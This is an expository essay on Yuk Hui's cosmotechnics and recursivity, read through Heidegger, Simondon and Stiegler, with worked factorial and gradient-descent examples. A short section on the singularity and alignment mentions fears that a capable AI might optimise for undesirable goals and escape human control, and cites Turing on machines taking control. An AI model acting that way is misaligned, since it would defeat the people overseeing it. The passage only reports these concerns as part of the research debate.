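# Yuk Hui's cosmotechnics and recursivity as a philosophy of AI and the singularity

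## Background: technology in continental philosophy, feedback machines and the singularity

Yuk Hui, a Hong Kong philosopher, holds that several kinds of technology have existed and could exist again, although people usually speak of technology as one thing that some societies have more of than others. He uses *cosmotechnics* for technical activity that joins a culture's view of the cosmos to its moral order. He also holds that artificial intelligence is the latest stage in the development of self-correcting machines, which philosophers described before engineers built them. Together, these claims raise the question of what follows for AI, and for the values it should serve, if technology comes in several kinds.

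Hui studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong, then wrote a doctorate at Goldsmiths in London under the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. He is now a professor at Erasmus University Rotterdam, whose profile, *prof.dr. Y (Yuk) Hui*, lists seven monographs. *On the Existence of Digital Objects* and *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, the book on cosmotechnics, both appeared in 2016. In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), Hui traces the idea of a self-correcting process from Kant's theory of judgement to learning machines. *Art and Cosmotechnics* followed in 2021, and *Post-Europe* and *Machine and Sovereignty* in 2024. The newest book, *Kant Machine* (2026), is the closest to AI research. According to the university's announcement, *Yuk Hui Publishes New Book Kant Machine*, Hui reads Kant alongside Turing, Wiener, Hinton and other pioneers of computing, and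 asks what would count as an intelligent machine, whether machines can be moral and whether an algorithm for perpetual peace exists.

Hui works in what English-speaking philosophers call continental philosophy, the mostly German and French tradition that runs from Kant's successors through Hegel, Nietzsche and Heidegger to Derrida. Its writers tend to argue by rereading earlier philosophers and asking how a concept got its present meaning, while "analytic" philosophers tend to set out premises and test them one at a time. Many of Hui's arguments are readings of Heidegger or Simondon, so readers need to know roughly what those two thought to see where he departs from them.

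### Heidegger and the world as a resource

Hui borrowed the title of his China book from *The Question Concerning Technology*, a lecture that Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) gave in 1953. Heidegger described technology as "a way of revealing". He accepted the ordinary view that technology is a human activity and a means to an end, and thought it as correct for a radar station as for a weather vane. But he considered it incomplete because it leaves out how the world appears to people who live with technology.

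Heidegger argues mostly through examples. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, whereas a mining company treats land as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal so that its heat is on call for a factory. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries without changing it, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger grants that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but only as an object on call for tour groups that the vacation industry sends there.

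He called anything that appears in this way, as ready for further use, *standing-reserve*, and he called the whole arrangement *enframing*. *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, the English edition, describes enframing as "the way in which the real reveals itself as standing-reserve". Enframing is not mechanical, so nobody can remove it by building a better machine or destroying a bad one.

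The contrast between old and new technology is less sharp than the examples suggest. Medieval millers dammed streams into ponds so they could use the water when they needed it, which looks like the kind of storage that Heidegger reserved for modern technology. His defenders can answer that he was describing an attitude that has become general, not claiming that storage began at a particular date. That is probably the best reading, though it makes his claim harder to test.

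Hui objects that Heidegger told a single story, which runs from Greek philosophy to the power station and includes the rest of the world only once modern technology arrives there. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, Hui quotes a notebook of the 1940s in which Heidegger called the sciences and technology "necessarily international", whereas thinking needs a home and a people. Hui separates three terms. *Technics* is the general name for all making and practice. *Techne* is the Greek understanding of it as a bringing-forth. *Technology* is what developed in modern Europe, in the direction of ever more automation. This distinction makes it possible to ask what technics was in China before modernisation without assuming that it was a version of *techne*.

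### Feedback, and the end of philosophy

Hui also draws on Heidegger's remark about machines that regulate themselves. A thermostat is a simple example. If someone sets it to 20 degrees in a room at 17, it compares the two temperatures and switches the boiler on. It keeps measuring as the room warms and switches the boiler off at around 20. The room then cools, and the cycle repeats. This process is called *feedback* because the result of one action becomes the input to the next.

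Two features of the thermostat matter for what Hui later says about AI. First, it works without any description of what cools the room, such as winter or an open window. It registers only a falling temperature, which the boiler then corrects. Second, the target of 20 degrees comes from outside the feedback loop, because a person set the dial.

In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues found the same pattern in anti-aircraft guns and in nervous systems, and Wiener named the study of it *cybernetics*, after the Greek word for a steersman. In a 1964 lecture on the end of philosophy, published in volume 14 of his collected works, Heidegger predicted that cybernetics would soon guide the other sciences as their "new fundamental science". He described it as the theory of how to steer human labour, and he thought that under it language becomes an exchange of news and scientists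 come to equate truth with whatever works. For Heidegger, philosophy ends here by completing itself. The sciences take over its old tasks, and the need to ask what technology is presumably dies away.

Heidegger's forecast was wrong about cybernetics as a discipline, since few scientists today would call themselves cyberneticians, but it has held up better as a forecast about method. Engineers who train neural networks also repeatedly measure the gap between an output and a target and use it to adjust the network's settings. Heidegger further claimed that people would stop asking about technology at all, which seems wrong on its face given how much they now write about AI. He would presumably have replied that most of this writing supports his point, because it asks how to steer AI well.

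### Simondon and the life of machines

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) objected to classifying machines by their use. A spring engine and a steam engine are both engines, but a spring engine works more like a crossbow than like a steam engine. In *Genesis of the Technical Object*, the first chapter of *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he proposed defining a machine by its line of descent and tracing that line by examining how the parts work together.

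Simondon called the merging of several functions in one part *concretization*. On the earliest air-cooled engines, the fins were an addition to the cylinder head that only cooled it. On later ones, they also act as ribs that keep the head from deforming under gas pressure. This lets the head be thinner, so it sheds heat faster. An engine that depends on a water pump for cooling is less concrete, because the pump is a separate system that can fail and ruin the rest, while an air-cooled engine loses heat simply by running.

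This is the sense in which machines have a mode of existence of their own. They develop through an internal necessity that buyers and factory owners do not control, and Simondon even said that stable types made the production line possible, not the reverse. Hui has learned a lot from him, but this doctrine is hard to reconcile with Hui's claim that there are many technologies. Simondon thought that human needs vary without limit, whereas "there are far fewer technical species than there are usages". If function already limits an engine to a few workable designs, a culture's view of the cosmos can have little influence on its design. Hui has to locate the difference between technologies in what machines are for and how they fit into a life, or else show that the necessity is weaker than Simondon believed. Simondon's own chapter leaves some room for the second option, since he notes that for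 some uses an engine of 1910 remains superior to one of 1956 because it tolerates overheating.

Simondon also had a theory of what machines did to workers, which Barthélémy (2012) explains in *Glossary* through the idea of the tool-carrier. A craftsman carries the tools and stands at the centre of production, but in a factory the machine carries them and the worker becomes its auxiliary. Simondon regarded this as both a physical and a mental loss, and criticised Marx for missing it, since it persists when the state takes over the factory. He wanted machines to carry the tools entirely and humans to repair and oversee them, rather than a return to the craftsman's role. Barthélémy places this view in the tradition of utopian socialism and notes that it presupposes a complete reform of the system of labour.

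Simondon thought people resist this future because their culture acts as a defence against technics, and they treat machines either as neutral instruments or as monsters. *Introduction to Simondon*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, contrasts him with Heidegger on this point. Heidegger preferred handcraft and poetry and so, according to the essay, kept the norms of a pre-industrial world. Simondon wanted to bring machines back into culture by teaching people enough about them.

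He also had reservations about cybernetics. He thought a perfect automaton was a contradiction, because a machine with no margin of indeterminacy could not take in information. He also doubted that a society regulates itself like a thermostat. Technics serves local ends in a small closed society, but industry and communication networks act at the scale of the planet, and their effects come back late and in amounts nobody can calculate exactly.

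### Tools as memory

Heidegger and Simondon both took the existence of humans and machines as their starting point. The anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986) asked how humans came to exist. Walking upright freed our ancestors' hands, and he argued that from then on evolution continued partly outside the body. Blades took over work from teeth and nails, and written lists later took over work from the brain. Hui follows Leroi-Gourhan in calling this *exteriorisation*.

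Leroi-Gourhan also tried to explain why tools around the world are similar but not identical. He distinguished a *technical tendency*, which is necessary and universal, from *technical facts*, which arise when the tendency meets the contingent conditions of a place. For example, the invention of the wheel belongs to the tendency, while whether the wheel has spokes is a technical fact.

Stiegler (1952–2020) turned this into a philosophical thesis that toolmaking and the human came about together, so there was never a complete human being who then picked up tools. He liked to illustrate this with a myth from Plato's *Protagoras*. The Titan Epimetheus hands out skills to the animals and forgets to keep any for humans, so his brother Prometheus steals fire and craft for them. In this telling, humans have no nature of their own and must make up for the lack with technics. The things they make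 also work as memory. A flint knife preserves something of its maker's gestures, so a child who learns to use one inherits a past that the child never lived through and that no gene carries. Stiegler accused Western philosophers of having forgotten this from the start.

If Stiegler is right, people formed their values with earlier tools, such as writing and print, and will go on forming them with AI. This complicates the aim of building machines that serve human values, since those values will keep changing, partly because of the machines. It does not make the aim hopeless, as parents also shape the children whose wishes they try to respect.

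Hui accepts much of this, saying that one can hardly deny that technics extends the body and stores memory outside it. But he doubts that Leroi-Gourhan's accidents of place can explain why technologies diverged so widely and developed at such different speeds. He thinks the explanation must also include cosmology and metaphysics, which Leroi-Gourhan rarely discussed.

### The singularity and alignment

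The *singularity* is a predicted point at which machines improve themselves faster than humans can follow or control. The usual reasoning is that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better successor, which could do the same again. This is also a feedback loop, but each gain enlarges the next, whereas a thermostat reduces the gap between the actual temperature and its setting. As early as 1951, Alan Turing spoke of thinking machines that might outstrip human powers and take control.

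*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values they are meant to. Researchers do not always use the word in the same way. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, found three ideals in the literature. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does the task its users set. Others consider its social setting and call it misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends, such as the spread of misinformation. A third group fears that a very capable system will optimise for something undesirable and escape human control.

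These ideals can conflict. If engineers get a language model to state fewer falsehoods, people who worry about misinformation will be pleased, but those who worry about a takeover may object that the engineers have made the system more competent without adding any safeguard.

For Hui's purposes, it is more useful to distinguish the question of whose values a system should follow from the question of whether it reliably follows any. A family can disagree about the temperature setting on a thermostat that works perfectly, or agree on 20 degrees and have a thermostat that sticks. Engineers could likewise, in principle, make AI reliable without settling whose values it should follow. Hui's claim that there are several kinds of technology bears mainly on the question of whose values to follow, and it includes no method for making a system do what anyone has decided it should.

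## 2016–2017: Cosmotechnics, the claim that there is more than one technology

*The Question Concerning Technology in China* is Hui's first extended argument that there is more than one kind of technology. It opens by criticizing how East Asian readers interpreted Heidegger. Many liked him because his lecture on technology seemed to explain what war and industry had done to their countries, and his advice to let things be sounded like the Daoist idea of *wu wei*, or non-action. Hui thinks they conceded too much, because setting Eastern wisdom against Western machines assumes that there is only one kind of machine, so the East can contribute values but no technology of its own.

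Hui finds the same assumption in one of Heidegger's notebooks from the 1940s, where Heidegger supposed that China would become "free" for technology only if communism came to rule there. Hui takes "free" to mean that the Chinese would have no means of reflecting on technology or changing it, and he thinks this is roughly what happened. In the interview *For a philosophy of technology in China*, Lovink (2017) asked Hui why a German fascist philosopher should have anything to teach China. Hui answered that Heidegger had moved the question of technology from economics to metaphysics, and that the limits of Heidegger's answer were as useful as the answer itself.

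Hui's own argument depends on that move. Heidegger held that modern technology grew out of one way of understanding what exists, which began with the Greeks. China did not have Greek metaphysics. So if Heidegger was right, Chinese artisans worked from some other understanding, and it would be a mistake to describe their work as an early or unfinished version of European technology. Hui hypothesizes that technics, as certain European philosophers define it, never existed in China, a claim he expects to surprise people. His argument needs Heidegger's premise, which a historian who thinks that coal, trade and war produced modern technology has no reason to accept.

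Some of his evidence comes from Chinese myths about the origin of technics, which have no thief like Prometheus. Nüwa makes humans out of clay and repairs the broken sky with stones of five colours. Fuxi invents the eight trigrams, the basis of the *I Ching* (*Book of Changes*). Shennong, the "divine farmer", invents agriculture and medicine and risks poisoning himself by trying hundreds of plants to find out which are edible. All three were tribal leaders whom people recognised as gods only after their deaths, and in Hui's reading they gave humans technics out of benevolence.

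Myths are weak evidence about engineering, since smiths who worship different gods can work metal in the same way. But they do support the narrower point that calling the human urge to build "Promethean" describes humanity with a Greek story. Hui thinks applying that story to everyone risks a subtle form of colonialism.

### What the word means

Hui's preliminary definition of cosmotechnics is "the unification between the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities". He uses "cosmic order" to mean how a people understands the structure of the world, including the heavens, the seasons and the animals. The moral order is what people owe one another and the rest of that world.

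Hui takes one example from the anthropologist Tim Ingold, who reports that the Cree of northeastern Canada say reindeer are easy to kill because the animals offer themselves to the hunter out of good will or even love. On this view, a hunter who shoots a reindeer is accepting a gift, so his technique involves a belief about animals and an obligation towards them. Chinese medicine is another example, because physicians describe the body in the terms that cosmologists use for the universe, such as yin and yang.

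In China the link between the two orders is called *ganying*, literally "feeling and response", which Hui translates as resonance. Heaven and human beings respond to each other, so the seasons can give a ruler a reason to act or to hold back. For instance, a state should avoid executing criminals in spring. This gives the definition more content than it seems to have at first, because the obligation comes from the cosmos itself, without anyone having to agree to it or command it.

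Hui thinks the modern West also has a cosmotechnics. The anthropologist Philippe Descola uses *naturalism* for the view that humans share a physical nature with everything else but differ in having minds and culture. Descola considers this view marginal among the world's cultures and contrasts it with what he calls animism, totemism and analogism. For Hui, naturalism is the cosmotechnics in which the cosmos becomes a stock of resources. He complains that Descola, by speaking of "practice", overlooks tools. He also doubts that a change in how Europeans view nature would free other cultures to resume their old cosmologies, because modern technology and colonisation have already remade those cultures.

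This makes the concept very broad, because if strip-mining also unites a cosmos with a morality, it is hard to see what technical activity would not. The word then describes an aspect of every technology but does not establish how many kinds of technology there are. Hui also told Lovink that the West no longer has a concept of cosmotechnics, because astrophysics has replaced cosmology there. He probably means that the West has a cosmotechnics but no longer recognises it as one, which would make the two statements compatible and explain why he thinks each culture has to work out its own.

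### Tools and the way

Hui describes the Chinese case with an old pair of terms, *qi* and *dao*. *Qi* (器) means a tool or vessel, and is a different word from the more familiar *qi* that means breath or energy. *Dao* (道) means the way or path. A classical commentary on the *I Ching* places dao "above forms" and qi "below forms". A qi, such as a knife or a bowl, takes up space. Dao is a principle rather than a thing, and in Hui's account humans and the heavens share it.

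The pair belongs together in Confucian ritual. The *Book of Rites* has a long section on ritual vessels, and according to Hui, its doctrine is that people can maintain morality only by using these vessels properly. For the Confucian, handling a vessel correctly is part of being respectful, though a modern reader might take the vessel as a symbol of respect that words could express equally well.

Hui prefers this pair to *jishu* and *keji*, the modern Chinese words for technique and technology. He thinks these recent coinages create the illusion that China always had an equivalent of the Western concept. e-flux's *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics*, a later conversation with Hui, adds that Japanese scholars first put many Western terms into Chinese characters, and China then adopted them. They translated "metaphysics", for example, with a phrase meaning the study of what is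 above forms. This gave a Greek discipline a name that had belonged to dao, and Hui wants to undo such equivalences.

Hui's best-known illustration, which he retells in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), is the story of the butcher Pao Ding from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. Pao Ding explains to a duke how he cuts up an ox. When he started, he saw the whole animal. After three years he saw only its parts. Now he works without looking and lets the blade slide into the gaps between bones and tendons. A good butcher needs a new knife every year because he cuts through tendons, and a bad one every month because he cuts through bones. Pao Ding has had his for nineteen years, and it is as sharp as if it had just come off the whetstone. When he reaches a difficult place, he slows down and feels for the way through. The duke replies that Pao Ding's account has taught him how to live.

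The butcher's knife stays undamaged because he follows the ox's natural structure. Hui concludes that nobody can perfect technics by perfecting a tool or a skill, since only dao can complete it.

Plato also uses the example of a butcher. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that a thinker should divide a subject at its natural joints, not hack through the parts as a clumsy butcher would. Plato draws advice about classification from this way of cutting, while the *Zhuangzi* draws advice about living. The comparison suits Hui's argument because the same technique has a different meaning in each tradition. But the story proves little about technology, since Pao Ding's knife is an ordinary knife. Hui himself warns that the story is only one example from antiquity and that his case needs a much longer history.

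### How the pair came apart

In that history, Hui finds Chinese thinkers rejoining qi and dao after each great crisis, with formulas such as "qi carries dao" or "qi in the service of dao". He borrows the word *episteme* from Michel Foucault, who used it for the structure that determines what can count as knowledge in a given period, and tentatively distinguishes three in China. After the Zhou dynasty fell, Confucians grounded political and personal conduct in a moral bond between humans and the heavens. After Buddhism became dominant under the late Tang, the neo-Confucians of the eleventh century restored that bond by adding an account of how the cosmos arose. The third crisis came in the mid-nineteenth century, when Britain defeated the Qing dynasty in the Opium Wars. Hui thinks the search for a new episteme then failed.

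The reformers of the Self-Strengthening Movement (1861–1895) blamed the defeat largely on China's lack of technology. They wanted to import Western science and machinery as instruments and leave Chinese thought as it was. Hui calls this plan "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from body, because the reformers assumed that China could adopt Western machines without changing how people thought. But Chinese thought changed too, as a reader of Stiegler would expect. A railway needs timetables and engineering schools, and these change what people study and how they spend the day. Using terms that Simondon took from Gestalt psychology, Hui says that technology became the "ground" of Chinese life, although the reformers had meant it to be only a "figure" on a Chinese ground.

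Hui says that Marxism discouraged reflection on technology in China because it assumed a universal concept of technology. Friedrich Engels had argued that tools made apes into humans, and according to Hui this became the Chinese Communist Party's scientific view. Until the 1990s, the philosophy of technology in China was called "dialectics of nature", after the title of Engels's manuscript. Hui calls the Cultural Revolution an extreme form of Westernisation, because it industrialised the country intensively, and he calls Deng Xiaoping "a great accelerationist". When Lovink asked whether there could be Chinese technology without Chinese thought, Hui replied that this is what exists now.

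The reply creates a difficulty for Hui, because if Western machines run well in Shenzhen without Greek metaphysics, then technology does detach from the culture it came from, which is roughly what Heidegger meant by calling it international. Hui can answer that the machines come with their own relation to the world, and that China has changed its cosmotechnics without choosing to. That position is coherent, but it means that no evidence about working machinery could count against it.

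Hui wants to use the old categories to find another way of taking up digital technology, not to return to antiquity. He grants that science has shown many ancient beliefs to be mistaken, and he says that reviving traditional metaphysics would not be enough. He also rejects the Kyoto School's wartime project of overcoming modernity, which he calls "metaphysical fascism". He admits that the 2017 essay explains the motive for this work and does not amount to a programme.

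### Needham's question

Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who became the best-known historian of Chinese science, asked why modern science and technology did not arise in China. Europeans still admired Chinese technology in the sixteenth century, but Europe later overtook China. The usual explanation is that European science changed in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Hui calls this explanation accidental because it relies on an event, and he looks for a metaphysical explanation instead.

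Hui thinks the most sophisticated answer he considers is that of Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), a New Confucian philosopher. Kant had distinguished *phenomena*, things as they appear to us, from *noumena*, things as they are in themselves, and had denied that humans can have direct insight into noumena. Mou concluded that Chinese philosophy had always been concerned with noumena and had cultivated the insight that Kant ruled out. In his view, European thinkers stayed with phenomena, where measurement and analysis are useful, while Chinese thinkers treated phenomena as a step toward something higher and so had less reason to develop a science of them. Mou believed Chinese thinkers could still develop one if the moral mind limited itself and became an observer.

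Hui thinks Mou was right to look for a connection between the two kinds of metaphysics but too idealist about how to make it. Mou expected the mind to produce modern science out of itself and had almost nothing to say about tools. Hui therefore suggests that Chinese thinkers never elaborated on time or geometry, and that this may have been one of the cultural conditions under which Chinese technology developed.

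That "may" is appropriate. Chinese mathematicians calculated areas and volumes with great skill, so the claim has to be about deductive geometry like Euclid's. Economic historians also have rival explanations, such as the price of coal and labour, and a comparison of two civilisations can hardly decide between these and Hui's.

I find it more awkward that the question fits badly with the rest of his project.

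Asking why modern science did not arise in China presupposes a single path of development on which China stopped. Hui rejects that idea, and he even opposes the search for "Asian modernities" because it keeps Europe's timeline. Yet he answers the question by listing things that China lacked. He says that he wants to turn the lack into a positive concept, but explaining China's history by what was absent still means measuring China against Europe.

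### Universal and not universal

Hui frames the problem as an *antinomy*, Kant's term for two contradictory statements that both seem provable. The thesis is that technology is an anthropological universal, because people everywhere extend their organs and store memory outside the body. The antithesis is that technology is not universal, because particular cosmologies enable and constrain it in ways that go beyond function or utility, so there are many cosmotechnics.

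The 2016 version of the antinomy is better worded because it concerns *technics*. The 2017 version concerns *technology*, a word the book had reserved for what developed in modern Europe. If the word means that, the antithesis is true by definition, and there is no antinomy left to resolve.

Kant resolved his antinomy of freedom and causation by arguing that both sides could be true in different respects. Hui similarly argues that a technical object is universal in what it does for the body, but not necessarily in its cosmological meaning. A needle extends the hand of both a surgeon and an acupuncturist, but the acupuncturist places it according to a map of channels that the surgeon doesn't recognise. The cosmology here affects how someone uses the tool as well as what they think about it.

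So both statements can be true, provided that the antithesis is about meaning, purpose and use. Hui sometimes goes further and speaks of technologies that differ in their underlying knowledge and of futures that diverge. To support this, he would need cases in which a cosmology changed how a device works. Simondon's view that function allows only a few workable designs is a reason to doubt this stronger claim.

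Family records are a small test, because they bring a view of the world into software. A genealogy program designed in Europe might have one category for "brother" and one for "uncle". Chinese has separate words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother. Everyday Chinese also distinguishes elder from younger brothers, as Japanese does with siblings. A record that lists a man only as "uncle" omits what a Chinese family needs to know how to address him and how much deference he is due. Hui counts family hierarchy among what Chinese cosmology orders, so the designers would have built one moral order into the data format and left another out, probably without noticing.

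But a programmer can easily fix this by adding fields for birth order and for the mother's or father's side, without changing the database underneath. Leroi-Gourhan would have called this a technical fact, like the spokes of a wheel. The case supports Hui's view that categories that look neutral can come from one culture, but it gives no reason to expect a Chinese kind of database.

### Which comes first, the tools or the cosmos?

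Hui's solution combines views from Stiegler and Heidegger, who disagree. He takes from Stiegler the view that humans have no world prior to their tools. He shares Heidegger's view that something other than tools determines what technology becomes, but replaces Heidegger's single history of being with many cosmologies. He asks whether a Chinese philosophy that adopts Stiegler's standpoint would be imposing Europe on China again, and answers "not necessarily". The harder problem is that, for Stiegler, a people's picture of the heavens itself depends on its instruments. If so, cosmology can't be the independent cause that explains why technologies differ.

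Pavanini takes up this point in *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective* and finds that Hui wavers. In one passage, Hui says that a change in technical life directly alters a people's view of what exists. In the remark about time and geometry, the influence runs the other way, from Chinese thought to Chinese technology. Pavanini proposes a circle in which tools shape how a culture sees the world, and that view influences which tools it develops or adopts.

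Pavanini's example is drug use. In Australian Aboriginal communities, psychoactive substances taken in structured rituals long helped to hold people together across generations. After colonisation broke up their culture, people drank imported alcohol to escape that loss. Pavanini regards this as much the same technical practice with the opposite function. The substances differ, which weakens the comparison, but the setting changed most. Like the butcher's knife, the example shows that what a technique means and does for people can differ while the technique itself changes little.

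The answer that cosmology and technology shape each other is sensible, and Hui's word "unification" may already imply it. But this answer makes his theory explain less, because only detailed history, not a general appeal to Chinese or Greek cosmology, can then establish which mattered more in a given case.

Pavanini also argues that if a culture's techniques shape how its members classify things, they will also shape what those members find when they study another culture's techniques. He recommends making the comparison explicit and starting with techniques that can represent themselves, such as writing, drawing and calculation, because people use these to reflect on what they do. Hui's own account shows why the investigator's background matters. In 2017 he explained qi and dao by assigning dao to the noumenon and qi to the phenomenon, a Kantian distinction that reached him through Mou's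 reading of Kant.

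## 2019: Recursivity, from Kant's reflective judgement to learning machines

Joseph Needham, whose question about Chinese science Hui took up in 2016, described Chinese philosophy as a kind of *organicism*, which explains a living thing by the way the whole organises its parts. Hui told Lovink that readers could take *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) as a footnote to his discussion of Needham, although most of the 317-page book concerns Europeans.

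Hui argues that organicism, which many people still regard as a cure for industrial society, has become the working principle of industry's newest machines. If he is right, critics can no longer dismiss computers as rigid and lifeless, and they can't expect much from appeals to wholeness or harmony, whether drawn from Romantic poetry or Chinese thought.

### A watch and a tree

The older view is *mechanism*, which Hui associates above all with Descartes. A mechanist explains things by chains of causes, which Hui calls *linear causality*. In a watch, for example, the spring turns one wheel and that wheel turns the next. Hui points out in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023) that the whole watch stops when one gear fails.

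Kant also used a watch, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), to show what a mechanist cannot explain. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch that loses a part never grows a new one. A tree grows new leaves, which in turn feed the tree, so each part is both a cause and an effect of the others. Kant concluded that people can only make sense of an organism by thinking of it as a whole that organises itself.

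Thinking of it this way takes a special kind of judgement. In *determinative* judgement, people already have a rule and apply it to a case, as a traffic officer applies a speed limit to a car. In *reflective* judgement, they have only the case and must search for the rule. A naturalist who finds a strange organ in an unknown animal assumes it serves some purpose and investigates on that assumption. Someone who finds a painting beautiful also judges without a rule for beauty. Hui sees reflective judgement as the forerunner of recursivity, because it moves between the particular case and a whole that the person does not yet have. He cites Simondon's remark that Kant could deal with cybernetics only in this book.

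That remark omits Kant's reservation. He thought we have to judge organisms *as if* they had purposes, but he did not claim to know that they do. For him, reflective judgement was something people do when their knowledge runs out, which is very different from a process that goes on in nature or inside a machine.

### From Schelling to Wiener

F. W. J. Schelling (1775–1854) turned Kant's way of judging nature into a description of nature itself. In *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, a review of the book, Erkan (2020) explains that Schelling saw nature as a self-organising system in which each organism is a whole of its own and also open to the influence of others. Hui connects this philosophy of nature with twentieth-century biological organicism, to which Needham belonged before he turned to the study of China.

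Hegel contributed a logic, the dialectic, in which contradictions move thinking forward. A thought leads to its opposite, and a richer thought then incorporates both. Hegel begins with pure being, which has no qualities and so turns out to be indistinguishable from nothing. The idea of *becoming* then contains both being and nothing.

Gotthard Günther (1900–1984), a German philosopher who later worked in an American cybernetics laboratory, claimed that cybernetics puts this logic into operation. Hui (2024) explains in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* that Günther also thought it pointed beyond Aristotle's two values, true and false. The comparison with Hegel makes sense in that a thermostat also responds to whatever departs from its setting. But a cold room does not contradict a setting of 20 degrees in the way that Hegel's concept of nothing contradicts his concept of being, and engineers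 built feedback devices without drawing on Hegel. Günther found a similarity of form, which is a weaker connection than his word "realisation" suggests.

The first chapter of Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* contrasts two ideas of time. The motion of the planets would still obey Newton's laws if a film of it were run backwards, whereas Henri Bergson (1859–1941) had argued that living things carry their past with them and create something new. *Vitalists* explained this with a special force that only living things have. Wiener answered that modern automatic machines exist in Bergson's kind of time too. In an article also titled *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained feedback by describing how someone picks up a pencil. The arm moves so that the amount by which the pencil is "not yet picked up" decreases at each stage, without the person directing each muscle in turn. A machine can reduce a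 gap in the same way without any vital force, so Wiener consigned the dispute between mechanists and vitalists to "the limbo of badly posed questions".

Hui calls the outcome *mechano-organicism*, because machines now assimilate some of the behaviour of organisms. He accepts that Wiener made the old opposition useless to critics of technology, but adds that "resemblance does not mean equivalence". The pencil example supports this caution, because it shows that an arm and a machine can both close a gap but does not settle whether any machine maintains and reproduces itself as Kant's tree does.

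### How an accident becomes useful

Hui treats feedback as a form of *recursion*, by which he means an operation that keeps returning to itself "in order to know and determine itself". He writes the linear chain as A–B–C and the recursive one as A–B–C–A′. The prime on the last letter indicates that the process comes back changed, so it resembles a spiral more than a circle.

A recursive system changes through contingency. Suppose an online shop tells its customers how long a delivery will take. If a programmer has fixed the estimate at two days, a flood makes it wrong, and it stays wrong until somebody rewrites the program. If the program adjusts its estimate after every delivery, late parcels improve the estimate, at least in a place where floods recur. Without surprises, the program would have nothing to learn from. Díaz Alva (2023), in *Technics and Contingency*, quotes Hui's claim that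 the recursive mode "demands constant contingencies", and his description of algorithms that "domesticate different forms of contingency in order to render them useful".

The same ability worries Hui, because if every surprise makes a system better at predicting the next one, less and less of what it can register remains foreign to it. He calls cybernetics "a thinking of totalization" because, like Hegel's logic, it is meant to absorb whatever is other than itself. In his view, the danger may now come from technology that overcomes the oppositions between human and machine or culture and nature by taking in both sides, rather than from the dualism that sets them against each other.

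The Guimbal turbine, one of Simondon's favourite machines, illustrates the point. It sits in a river inside a casing of oil, and the river both drives and cools it. A stronger current makes the turbine run faster and produce more heat, but it also carries the heat away faster. Simondon admired this as reciprocity between technology and nature, and it is gentler than Heidegger's picture of the Rhine as a stock of water pressure. Hui objects that cybernetic logic still reduces the surroundings to their function. The design takes account of the river as force and coolant, but not of whether people downstream bury their dead beside it.

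Hui told Lovink that this totalizing tendency is already entering technical projects, from social credit systems to superintelligence. But feedback systems do not expand by themselves; a thermostat will never add a second sensor. Someone has to want more data and pay for the equipment that collects it. Hui partly grants this when he writes that capital has moved from a mechanistic model to an organismic one, which runs on data. In that case, the pressure to take in everything comes at least as much from business and government as from the logic of recursion, and Hui needs economic evidence as well as a reading of Hegel to support his case for totalization.

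### What returns in each calculation

As a student of computing, Hui admired recursion because a few lines of code could solve a problem that would otherwise need many. His example, in Lovink's unedited interview *On Recursivity and Contingency*, is the function f(x) = f(x − 1) + a, which calls itself. He then applies the word to feedback, organisms and machine learning. Small calculations show how much these have in common.

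The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A recursive program for factorials needs two rules: 1! equals 1, and any larger n! equals n × (n − 1)!. To find 4! the program must first find 3!, for which it needs 2!, for which it needs 1!. The first rule supplies that answer, and the waiting calculations then finish in reverse order:

- 1! = 1
- 2! = 2 × 1 = 2
- 3! = 3 × 2 = 6
- 4! = 4 × 6 = 24

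Each result returns to the calculation that needed it. The program learns nothing, and if someone asks for 4! again, it repeats the same steps. It doesn't benefit from accidents either. If a fault turns the 6 into a 7, the final answer is 28. So the program is as fragile as a watch, even though it is recursive in the strict sense.

That is awkward for Hui, because he supports his contrast between linear and recursive machines by citing Gödel's recursive functions and their equivalence to the Turing machine. Everything a digital computer can compute is recursive in Gödel's sense, including the output of the most rigid rule-following program. Hui says John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following English instructions, leaves out the recursive calculation of today's machines. But the man's instructions could be recursive too. Hui needs feedback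 and learning to distinguish ChatGPT from clockwork, which Gödel's functions do not supply.

*Gradient descent* is the usual method for training neural networks. Imagine that the shop's program has a single adjustable number, w, which is its estimate of the delivery time in days. A parcel takes 3 days. The program measures its error as (w − 3)², so an estimate of 0 has an error of 9. The slope of this error curve is 2(w − 3), and the method moves w a short way downhill. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is:

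new w = w − 0.1 × 2(w − 3)

Starting from w = 0, the slope is −6, so w becomes 0.6. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so w becomes 1.08. The error falls from 9 to 5.76, then to about 3.69, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3.

Here the rule uses the number it has adjusted as an input to its next adjustment. The program has learned in the thin sense that a past delivery now affects its later estimates. It can also use an accident. If a flood makes the next parcel take 5 days, the same rule (with 5 in place of 3) moves w from 1.08 to about 1.86, whereas another three-day delivery would have moved it only to 1.46. This is a very small example of what Hui means by domesticating contingency.

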